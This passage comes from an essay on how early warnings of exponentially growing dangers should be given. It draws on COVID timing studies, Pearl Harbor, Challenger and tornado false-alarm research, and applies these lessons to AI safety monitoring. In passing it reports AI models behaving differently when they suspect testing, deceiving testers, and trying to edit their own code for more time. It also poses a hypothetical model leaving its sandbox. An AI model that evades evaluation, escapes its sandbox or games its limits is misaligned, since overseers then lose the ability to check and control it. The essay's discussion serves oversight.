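| Response lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
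|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 91% |
| 6 months | 31% | 55% |
| 18 months | 3% | 17% |
| 30 months | 0.3% | 5% |

Eighteen months is a realistic lag between a law's passage and its taking effect. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the draft SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of three AI safety bills put forward in the US Congress. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage. If Congress took another year to pass it, the total delay would be 30 months.

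Suppose AI agents are breaking into computer systems, and 1,000 serious break-ins a month would overwhelm the people who repair the damage. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a lag of 18 months, the warning has to come when there are about 31 break-ins a month. If it takes 6.4 months to detect the growth, the growth has to become detectable at about nine a month, which is less than 1% of the harmful level. At that level, the break-ins would be easy to mistake for ordinary crime.

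The same draft bill also contains a much faster response. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders halting dangerous models almost immediately. If such an order took a month to work, researchers could wait to warn until there were more than 800 break-ins a month. A government with a quick response ready can therefore demand much stronger evidence before using it.

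Whether people can respond to an exponentially growing danger in time depends on how early they will take it seriously, how fast it grows and how long the response takes. Suppose the audience will not take a danger seriously until it reaches 10% of the harmful level. If the danger doubles every 3.6 months, that leaves 12 months to respond. A two-month response fits, but an 18-month response would have to start before the audience believed the warning. If the danger doubled every seven months, there would be 23 months left, enough even for the 18-month response. People who work on fast-growing dangers often say that one can react to exponential growth only too early or too late, which is true of slow institutions facing fast dangers but not in general.

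Warning two doublings too early makes people live with precautions for about seven months longer than necessary, while warning two doublings too late leaves them facing four times the danger that the precautions were designed for. Unless the precautions are very burdensome, this is a reason to err on the side of warning early.

### What a week was worth in 2020

COVID-19 gave researchers an unusually good chance to estimate the harm caused by delay. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, modelled how the virus spread within and between 3,142 US counties, accounting for commuting and unreported infections. They fitted the model to daily cases and deaths from 21 February to 3 May 2020 to estimate how much transmission fell as restrictions took hold after 15 March. They then reran the model with the same fall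 in transmission starting one or two weeks earlier.

In the first version of the analysis, from May 2020, acting one week earlier would have avoided about 35,000 deaths (95% range 28,000 to 42,000) by 3 May, or 54% of the total. Acting two weeks earlier would have avoided about 58,000, or 89%. In the New York area, acting one week earlier would have avoided 86% of deaths.

These estimates assume that people would have kept apart just as readily a week earlier, when the epidemic was much less visible. Pei and colleagues acknowledged that economic worries, logistics and public doubt make early action harder in practice than in a model. A Johns Hopkins University review of the study added that it assessed all the restrictions together, so it can't show which of them worked, and that its results apply mainly to densely populated cities. The count also stops on 3 May, when most Americans had not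 yet caught the virus, so an earlier response would have postponed some of these deaths rather than prevented them.

Studies of other countries support this. For England, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a similar method and found that locking down a week earlier would have cut confirmed cases by 1 June from about 158,000 to 41,000, a fall of 74%. Two weeks would have cut them by 93%. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave, explains why timing has such a large effect. If an epidemic is growing steadily, delaying the whole response by one doubling time doubles the infections and deaths.

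The English figures imply that cases were doubling about every 3.6 days. If a danger doubles every 3.6 months, a seven-month delay allows about as many doublings as England's lost week did.

All of these are simulations, but comparing what countries actually did also provides some evidence. Piovani and colleagues analyzed 37 mostly rich countries, according to a University of Washington summary. Each day's delay in banning mass gatherings was associated with 7% more deaths over the first wave, and each day's delay in closing schools with 4.4% more. The analysis suggests that deaths would have been about 44% lower on average if every country had taken both steps a week earlier. Countries that acted early may have differed in other ways that also saved lives, so this is weaker evidence about causes than the percentages suggest.

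Some of the delay came after the threat had been detected. By 15 March, more than six weeks had passed since the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. Slow detection mattered again when governments considered lifting the restrictions. Pei and colleagues simulated every county relaxing its rules on 4 May. Confirmed cases kept falling for almost two weeks, because a contagious person took about nine days to show up in the case count. The figures would have made reopening look safe while infections were already rising again. In these simulations, waiting one more week before restoring restrictions led to about 32,000 additional deaths by 1 July.

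*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* points out that an epidemic growing as fast as early COVID-19 leaves "effectively no time to learn" before someone has to decide whether to use a drastic measure. Holding that measure in reserve to learn more makes sense only after other measures have brought transmission under control. For the researcher at the AI company, this is an argument for asking first for something quick and temporary that slows the danger down, such as a limit on how many agents run at once, and investigating while it is in force.

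### When the assumptions fail

The password example assumed independent incidents, a known normal rate, steady growth and a known level of danger. All four assumptions can be false for real evidence about AI.

Incidents are often related. If a single fault produces six reports in one month, they add 3.16 to the CUSUM total, which is enough on its own to set off the one-a-year alarm. Publicity can also set it off, because people look harder and report more after a famous incident. The remedy is to count causes instead of reports, but someone has to investigate each report first. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe versions of the theory for dependent observations, but using them requires a model of the dependence.

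A mistake about the normal rate can be just as misleading. Suppose the company runs 50% more agents than last year and each is as safe as before. Incidents rise to 1.5 a month. The average monthly score is then slightly above zero, so the total gradually rises and the alarm will eventually sound, even though no model has become more dangerous. Counting incidents per thousand runs would avoid this.

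Test results are also weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such changes as a growing obstacle to oversight.

The example also assumed that incidents double once and then stay at two a month, while the danger behind them keeps growing. This could happen if the log records only one kind of misbehaviour and the model is getting better at others. If incidents grew as fast as the danger, the evidence would become stronger every month. A rough calculation that ignores chance variation suggests that the strict alarm would then go off at about 7.7 months instead of 12.4, when the danger had grown 4.4-fold instead of 11-fold. The one-a-year alarm would hardly change, at 6.3 months. Insisting on strong evidence therefore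 delays the alarm most when the visible incidents are a poor guide to the danger.

No one knows exactly how much AI-enabled hacking, or how long a time horizon, would be catastrophic. This uncertainty matters less when growth is exponential. If the estimate of the harmful level is ten times too high and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the harm arrives 12 months earlier than expected. A company that can respond in a few weeks may still cope, but a 12-month error could use up most of the time a legislature needs.

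Errors in the growth rate can matter as much. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic estimated that scores on a combined benchmark had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Suppose a danger used to double every seven months and its growth has sped up by a factor in that range. With an 18-month response lag, the right time to warn would be when the danger reaches 7% of the harmful level if the factor is 1.5, and 0.7% if it is 2.8.

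That acceleration was itself detected slowly. METR published its estimate about 13 months after the date from which it measured the faster growth. Halfway through that period, in April 2026, Lee wrote that the measurements were too noisy to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined. But several differently shaped curves fitted the data well, so it could not determine the growth rate precisely.

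People inside Anthropic could have known sooner. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks before METR's report. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.) Mowshowitz adds that an outsider who could see only the released models could still have argued that the Mythos model was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The data points that ruled this out came from Anthropic's unreleased models.

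## Why groups and institutions recognise threats late

Before many famous disasters, somebody had good evidence of the danger, sometimes months ahead, but the people around them explained it away or did nothing. Better data would therefore not have prevented every late warning. In a passage on Pearl Harbor that appears in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling partly blamed people's inability to act until they are certain the moment has come, "which is usually too late". He also listed procrastination, long internal disagreements, and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling.

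### Taking other people's calm as evidence

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When two actors sat with the student and ignored the smoke, only one of ten students did. They also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. In five of those groups nobody reported the smoke, even after it had filled the room, according to a psychology textbook from the New Mexico college CNM. If each student in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of the groups.

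Most of the students who stayed put did not describe themselves as frightened. They told the experimenters that they had taken the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour. Other people's calm seems to have changed what they believed, as well as making it awkward to get up. An anonymous survey of a team will therefore reveal fears that people are too embarrassed to voice, but it will miss fears they have already talked themselves out of. To capture those, each person has to write down a judgement before learning what the others think. A colleague's calm is good evidence only if the colleague reached it independently. The students' calm was not independent, because each was watching two others who were also watching them.

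This experiment was small, and the groups that sat still were in a sense right, because there was no fire. Later research found a weaker effect. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. If half of people would help when alone, roughly 36% would help when others were present. The effect was smaller when the situation was plainly dangerous and when the bystanders knew each other, so it may be weaker in a team of colleagues.

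A warning also needs only one person to give it. Philpot (2020) pointed out that even if each bystander in a group is less likely to step in, at least one may still do so. In security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, somebody intervened in about nine cases out of ten. But a fight is easy to recognise, while smoke from a vent or four odd test runs out of 200 could have several explanations. The smoke-filled room experiment is therefore probably the better guide for an AI researcher.

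### The argument over fire alarms

Yudkowsky built a well-known argument on this experiment in 2017. Smoke coming under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false. Yet people feel foolish reacting to smoke, while they leave without embarrassment when an alarm rings. Yudkowsky argued that this is because an alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too. He predicted that no such alarm would precede artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Every sign would be open to dispute, so people waiting for one that made concern respectable would wait until it was too late.

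Yudkowsky cited historical evidence that even inventors misjudge how close they are to succeeding. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky also described a conference panel that mostly agreed AGI was very far off. He asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions. One was a score of 80 to 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. A few months later, researchers made a large advance on that test, though they did not reach 80%.

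Grace replied in 2021 that alarms don't work this way even for fires. People often ignore them or wait to be told what to do. When an alarm does empty a building, it may be because it woke people up, because the noise was unbearable, because managers had ordered everyone out, or because it gave a cautious person a reason to leave besides their own fear. Most of these effects can be partial, and people can create them deliberately. Concern about a fire usually builds gradually, as one person mentions a smell, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Grace also observed that societies took precautions over the ozone layer and early genetic engineering without any single moment at which worrying became acceptable.

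Experiments support Grace's account of how alarms work. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, set off a loud, public fire alarm while people were matching pictures on a screen. In the real laboratory, 17 of the 25 people who were alone left, but only 3 of 25 left when an actor beside them glanced at the alarm and carried on working. When the actor left, 23 of 25 people left too. The pattern was similar in a virtual copy of the room, but a calm companion had less influence there.

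People may respond better to clear instructions than to alarms or signs of danger. In *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, researchers stopped a bus in a tunnel and surrounded it with artificial smoke. The passengers talked about the smoke but stayed in their seats, even after a siren started. The first nine got up only after a recorded voice told them to go to the nearest emergency exit. The passengers knew they were taking part in an evacuation experiment, so they may have been waiting for a cue to leave.

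Yudkowsky predicted that no sign would end the argument, and by December 2026 his prediction had held up well. Neither the Hugging Face break-in nor METR's November measurements had produced agreement.

He was less right about embarrassment. In 2017 he expected that even when the signs were blatant, people would say only that AGI might be ten or fifteen years off. By November 2026 Kokotajlo and Christiano were warning in public about the coming year. Concern had spread gradually, as Grace described, without an alarm. Such gradual spread may be too slow. If a danger doubles every 3.6 months, it grows a hundredfold during two more years of discussion.

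### Signals among noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of warning signs that nobody put together in time. American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, and in September 1941 they intercepted a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships in different parts of Pearl Harbor. Tokyo was also asking its agents about ships in other ports, so the request stood out less then than it does now. On 27 November Washington warned its commanders in Hawaii that war could be imminent. The army commander there thought the main danger was sabotage and had the aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, two radar operators reported a large formation of aircraft. An officer told them not to worry, because American bombers were due from roughly the same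 direction.

According to Stanford University Press's account of *Pearl Harbor*, the evidence before the attack was scattered across several agencies. Bureaucracy slowed some of it, and secrecy kept some of it from the people who needed it. Much of the rest pointed to a Japanese attack elsewhere, to the south or in Siberia. In the book's foreword, Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning that officials watched obsessively for a few familiar dangers.

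The same problem arises wherever monitoring produces more leads than people can follow. Suppose an AI company's systems log 10,000 oddities a month, ten of which come from a model with a dangerous tendency. A screening test that flags 90% of the dangerous cases and 1% of the harmless ones will flag about 109 cases, of which nine are dangerous. An investigator who has found innocent explanations for the first thirty will probably expect one for the thirty-first as well.

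In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts (1978) argued that intelligence failures are inevitable even with better organisation, because the evidence is ambiguous, leaders have little time, reforms decay, and most remedies cause new mistakes. Betts recalled that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never had time to read every analysis relevant to his work. Remedies cause new mistakes because correcting too much trust in finished assessments encourages too much trust in raw reports, and vice versa. Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, officials disregarded signs of an attack because finished assessments had concluded that war was unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers relied on the latest raw reports at the expense of careful analysis.

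Betts used the 1973 war as a rough test of whether reorganisation prevents intelligence failures. Reformers in Israel proposed changes such as a central evaluation unit and a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister. Betts matched each proposal with something the United States had already tried, yet American intelligence also failed to foresee the war. This suggests that a new office or reporting line won't be enough. It doesn't show that reforms are useless, since they may have prevented failures that nobody heard about.

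Betts also repeated a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues came with predictions of war, and every year the researcher denied them, later saying, "I was only wrong twice." The researcher's forecasts were right 96% of the time but had a zero probability of detecting a war. An organisation that rewards analysts for the share of their forecasts that come true will end up promoting people like this.

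Hindsight makes all these failures look more avoidable than they were. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged this in *Foresight-and Hindsight*, quoting Wohlstetter's remark that a signal is always crystal clear after the event. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reported that people who learned how an event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely all along. They also changed their minds about which facts had been relevant, largely without realising it.

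The experimental evidence for hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, the latest in 2025. But inquiries would mislead even if everyone remembered accurately. Investigators start from a disaster, such as Pearl Harbor, and search backwards for signs of it, and they rarely count how often the same signs appeared without a disaster following. Without that count they can't work out a likelihood ratio, so they can't tell whether the signs justified a warning at the time.

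### Making the worried prove their case

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared the cold would make the rings too stiff to seal. They wanted to wait until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), as they had been at the coldest launch so far. NASA officials objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then withdrew the advice. A joint leaked soon after ignition, and all seven astronauts died.

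Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor Morton Thiokol, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that the usual rule had been reversed the night before the launch. Normally a contractor had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it wasn't.

They couldn't, partly because of how they presented their evidence. Their charts showed that the worst leak had occurred on the coldest flight, but also showed damage on a flight at 75°F. The charts left out the flights without damage. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, all four at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 250.

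The statistician Siddhartha Dalal and two colleagues later used these records to estimate the risk. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 13% or more at Challenger's launch temperature of 31°F, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. A replacement shuttle cost about $1.7 billion. Even if waiting had cost $10 million, and even leaving out the astronauts' lives, the cost-loss rule would have put the warning threshold at about 0.7%. The officials who asked for proof of danger were therefore applying a standard more than a hundred times too strict. (Proof of safety would be an unreasonable demand too, since no rocket could meet it.)

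The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the decision to launch Challenger. She had expected to find managers breaking rules under pressure to launch, but concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that they had mostly followed them. The design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers studied it, decided that the safety margin was large enough, and accepted it. They then treated later damage of the same kind as normal, and compared worse damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Thiokol's own engineers had helped to approve these steps, which made it harder for them to explain in January 1986 why the danger was suddenly unacceptable.

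A run of successes made the space shuttle look safer than it was. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Shuttles had flown successfully 24 times before the disaster. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79%. The clean record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', so it was almost no evidence that the managers were right.

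AI companies could lower their standards in the same way. Suppose a company starts with the standard that a model should never leave its sandbox. One model does so in 4 of 200 runs, but it does no harm and the company sells it. If its successor leaves the sandbox in 6 runs, the team may well compare that with 4 instead of with zero.

### Warnings that people hear and don't act on

In a 1997 report for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, Alexander George and Jane Holl used the term "warning-response gap" for a different failure. Governments often receive a good warning of a war or massacre and still do nothing. George and Holl thought this was partly because it is easier for a leader to doubt the evidence than to choose a response when all the options may be expensive or unpopular. Betts had likewise observed that authorities "often hear but dismiss correct estimates", and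 concluded that failures of intelligence can't be separated from failures of policy.

Before the Rwandan genocide, the United Nations received a specific warning from the right person, with almost three months left to act. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill members of the Tutsi minority. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons, but headquarters forbade it because it feared another disaster like the one in Somalia three months earlier, when 18 American soldiers had died in a single battle. The genocide began in April.

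The World Health Organization (WHO) warned late about the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the response to its warning was weak. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January to consider whether the outbreak was an international emergency, but could not agree. Members who opposed a declaration pointed to the small number of cases outside China. The rules also provided no intermediate level of alert, and the committee suggested creating one. WHO, which critics had accused of exaggerating swine flu in 2009, declared the emergency on 30 January. By then there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

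An independent panel led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf reviewed these events for WHO's member states. It concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020, and could have told countries sooner to assume that the virus was spreading from person to person. It also criticised governments, most of which had waited to see what would happen, and called February 2020 a lost month.

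The delay after WHO's declaration seems to have mattered more than the delay before it. Of the 53 days between 22 January and 15 March, about when the United States began to impose restrictions, eight came before the declaration and 45 came after it. How much the eight days mattered depends on what governments were waiting for. If they needed a fixed time after the declaration to get ready, declaring a week earlier would have brought restrictions forward by a week, which could have prevented about half of American deaths up to early May, according to Pei and colleagues' model. If they were waiting until their own hospitals filled with patients, an earlier declaration would have changed very little. The panel's account fits the second explanation better. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS in 2003, began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, a month before the declaration.

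### When the first examples are feeble

An early warning can also make a later one harder to give. *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Many people ridiculed the claim, and Google fired him. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises an AI danger first, when the technology is still too weak to justify alarm, and that others rightly dismiss the warning but keep dismissing it out of habit as the technology improves.

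Groups recognise threats late partly because large groups are likely to produce false alarms. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a harmless system for a dangerous one. There is then a 63% chance that at least one of them will raise a false alarm. Listeners are right to give little weight to the first alarm from a large group, but they make a mistake if they then hold that person's poor judgement against everyone who later raises the same subject.

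Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples of warning signs that people once expected to be shocking. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the researchers testing them, and a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. They say the world did nothing in response. But these systems were weak and posed little danger, as Yudkowsky and Soares agree, so a mild reaction may have been sensible. Showing that the early examples did damage would require evidence that people later reacted less to a serious incident than they would have without them.

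According to a footnote in Betts's article, Israel's military command thought war more likely in May 1973 than in October. When no war came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his colleagues. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he failed to persuade them when he was right. This is a single case, and Betts heard about it privately from another scholar.

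Lemoine's subject recovered quite quickly. In 2024 Anthropic hired a researcher to work on whether AI models might have welfare that matters, and in 2025 it announced a research programme on the question. After three years the subject wasn't respectable everywhere, but it wasn't taboo either. The effect is therefore better understood as a risk than as a law, and the risk is greatest for dangers that grow quickly. During three years of lost credibility, a danger that doubles every decade would grow little, but one that doubles every 3.6 months would double ten times.

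### What an earlier warning would fix

Speaking up sooner helps most when people take their cues from one another. In Kinateder and Warren's laboratory evacuation experiment, the share of participants who left rose from 68% to 92% when one person walked out. The warning can be modest, because the first person to say that something looks wrong mainly makes others feel free to look closely. This is a strong argument for telling close colleagues early, while the evidence is still weak.

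Reporting sooner does much less to help people separate real warnings from noise, because earlier signs are usually weaker and a rule of reporting everything sooner produces more leads to sort through. Pearl Harbor's defenders needed someone who could see all the agencies' evidence together, and warnings specific enough that a commander could not mistake a warning of war for one of sabotage. A researcher can help by saying what other evidence should appear if the danger is real, so that others know what to look for.

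Boisjoly also had enough time. He wrote to Thiokol's management in July 1985, six months before the accident, that a failed joint could kill people. An earlier memo would probably have had no more effect. It would have helped to settle the lowest safe launch temperature in July, when no shuttle stood on the pad and no one had to explain a delay. Similarly, Dallaire's superiors would not have been braver if his cable had arrived in December. When leaders hear a warning and ignore it, more lead time helps only if somebody uses it to prepare a response or make one easier to carry out.

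The Lemoine effect means that warning earlier can do harm, mostly when the warning claims too much. Researchers can reduce that harm by saying plainly that the present system is harmless, if it is, and what change would make it dangerous. The researcher with the four odd runs could tell the rest of the team today and ask the manager to agree, before the next test, on how many such runs would delay the release. A public claim that the model is trying to escape should wait for much better evidence.

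## How common false alarms are, and what they cost

Researchers who warn sooner usually have weaker evidence, so more of their warnings will be false alarms. The harm from false alarms depends on whether people stop listening to warnings and on what they lose by acting when there is no danger. Most of the evidence on whether people stop listening comes from American tornado warnings, because there are thousands of them and about three-quarters are false.

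### Whether people stop listening

Tornadoes kill more people in places where more of the warnings are false. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for other factors, including the tornado's strength and how much notice people had, they found that expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher where an area's false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average area and a fairly bad one). False alarms and the amount of notice had effects of about the same size, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by issuing warnings more or less readily.

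In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of tornado warnings were false. The forecaster James Spann told The Christian Science Monitor that this high ratio had undoubtedly killed people in 2011 (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*). But casualty records don't show what the victims did when they heard the warning.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone in 17 places, within a month of a tornado or tornado warning there. Where the official false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

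These people didn't seem to know how many of the warnings in their area were false. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms there at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. Once Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors, the official ratio did not predict these ratings. One reason may be that the Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a warning proves false. People also disagreed about what a false alarm is. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and 2% said there was no such thing.

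In four online surveys of 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, also found that people did not know how common false alarms were. On average, participants guessed that 39% of their tornado warnings were false, when the true figure was about 87%. But the true rate did not predict whether they said they had acted on a warning, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. This may be because people who take shelter are more likely to remember that no tornado came than people who sleep through the warning.

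The two surveys disagree partly because of the counties Lim and colleagues sampled. About 30% of their participants lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. A typical participant's county had issued about a dozen warnings. If one of twelve warnings is followed by a tornado, the false alarm ratio is 92%, and if none is, it is 100%. Residents would probably not notice that difference, but a change from 50% to 75% might still matter.

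Lim's surveys had enough data to detect an effect as large as Trainor's 18%. Their published significance levels imply that a ten-point rise in the false-alarm ratio is unlikely to have cut the odds of acting by more than about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other.

Trainor's result is also less solid than you might expect from 804 interviews. Everyone in a county has the same official ratio, so the study effectively compared 17 places, and it did not adjust for how violent each storm was. The response rate was 11%, and people over 65 made up 31% of the sample but 13% of the local population. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution. The main weakness of Lim's surveys is that they relied on participants' memories of a tornado that might have happened years earlier.

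Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who gets the false alarms. In the 1980s the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks, then cancelled them, and found that each cancellation made the next threat less credible. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a newer online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, in which participants received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection against extreme weather. Those whose forecasts often raised false alarms spent less on protection than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whatever the forecast was, because they had stopped trusting the all clear. Failing to warn can therefore also reduce a forecaster's credibility.

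A University of Washington experiment also found that false alarms made people less willing to follow weather warnings. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests*, warnings worked best when they included a probability. But Lim and colleagues note that a modest cut in the false alarm ratio made no significant difference to compliance.

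Other recent results are less clear. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* surveyed 419 residents of Chiba, Japan, after a tropical storm in 2023. Residents who had believed false alarms were common were about as likely to protect themselves as similar residents who had not. In the driving experiment reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored the warning sounds even when these were fairly reliable.

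The most likely explanation for these mixed findings is that false alarms put people off when they notice them. Participants in a laboratory see how every warning turns out, often within seconds. People in tornado country mostly don't keep count of false alarms, and many are relieved when nothing happens. In Lim's surveys, 58% said that a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning, while 38% said they would second-guess it. A public warning from a named AI researcher is more like a laboratory warning, because anyone can check later whether it came true.

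### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

When governments act on a false alarm, they may ban a useful product or waste money. Critics of the precautionary principle say this happens all the time. The European Environment Agency once invited industry representatives to send it examples and got none it could use. Hansen and Tickner then collected 88 alleged false alarms from books, articles, websites and interviews for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Most of the allegations came from a handful of critics, and Hansen and Tickner confirmed four of the 88.

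To count as what they call a regulatory false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Later evidence must also have shown, with at least "high confidence" (67% to 95%), that the suspected risk did not exist. The 88 cases divided like this:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
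|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

This definition keeps the count low, partly because it excludes alarms that did harm without any regulation. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell because parents were frightened. In the ordinary sense, this was one of the most damaging false alarms in recent medicine, but Hansen and Tickner left it out of their four because health agencies had recommended the vaccine throughout.

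The second condition is also hard to meet because proving that something is harmless is difficult. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A fear can therefore remain unsettled indefinitely, even if scientists have failed to confirm it for decades.

A real but exaggerated risk doesn't count as a false alarm either. Critics had described acid rain as little or no threat to American forests. An official assessment in 1996 found that most forests were not known to be suffering but some sensitive ones were, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. Hansen and Tickner therefore classed acid rain as a real risk. That fairly answers the claim that acid rain was harmless, but it doesn't settle whether any particular rule was worth its cost.

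The false alarm ratio should therefore be calculated from the 32 cases where regulators acted and the evidence settled whether the risk was real, rather than from all 88. Four of those 32 were false alarms, or 13%. If all the unsettled fears eventually proved groundless, the figure would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. Even these percentages describe a list that critics chose because they thought the alarms were false, and Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The list does show that critics were often wrong about their own examples, since at least 28 of the 88 precautions they considered needless concerned real dangers.

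Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precautions that are otherwise warranted. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, drew much the same conclusion from the same cases. But as Hansen and Tickner suggest, regulators may have had few false positives because they demanded so much evidence before acting. If so, we can't tell from the record how many they would have if they required less.

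One of the four confirmed cases was much more serious than the other three, which did fairly limited damage. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungal disease to ruin the harvest again, but the disease came back much weaker. The United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it did so in a way that doesn't apply to people. For many years, American regulators also stopped approving new uses of radiation to kill germs in food, but other ways of keeping food safe were available.

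### The swine flu programme of 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of influenza, which scientists called swine flu. It resembled the virus that caused the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people.

What experts then believed about influenza made this look ominous. New strains tended to appear at a low level late in one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next. Under one theory, major epidemics came every 11 years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Under another, dangerous strains came back after 60 or 70 years, and almost 60 had passed since 1918. Nobody knew of a new strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic.

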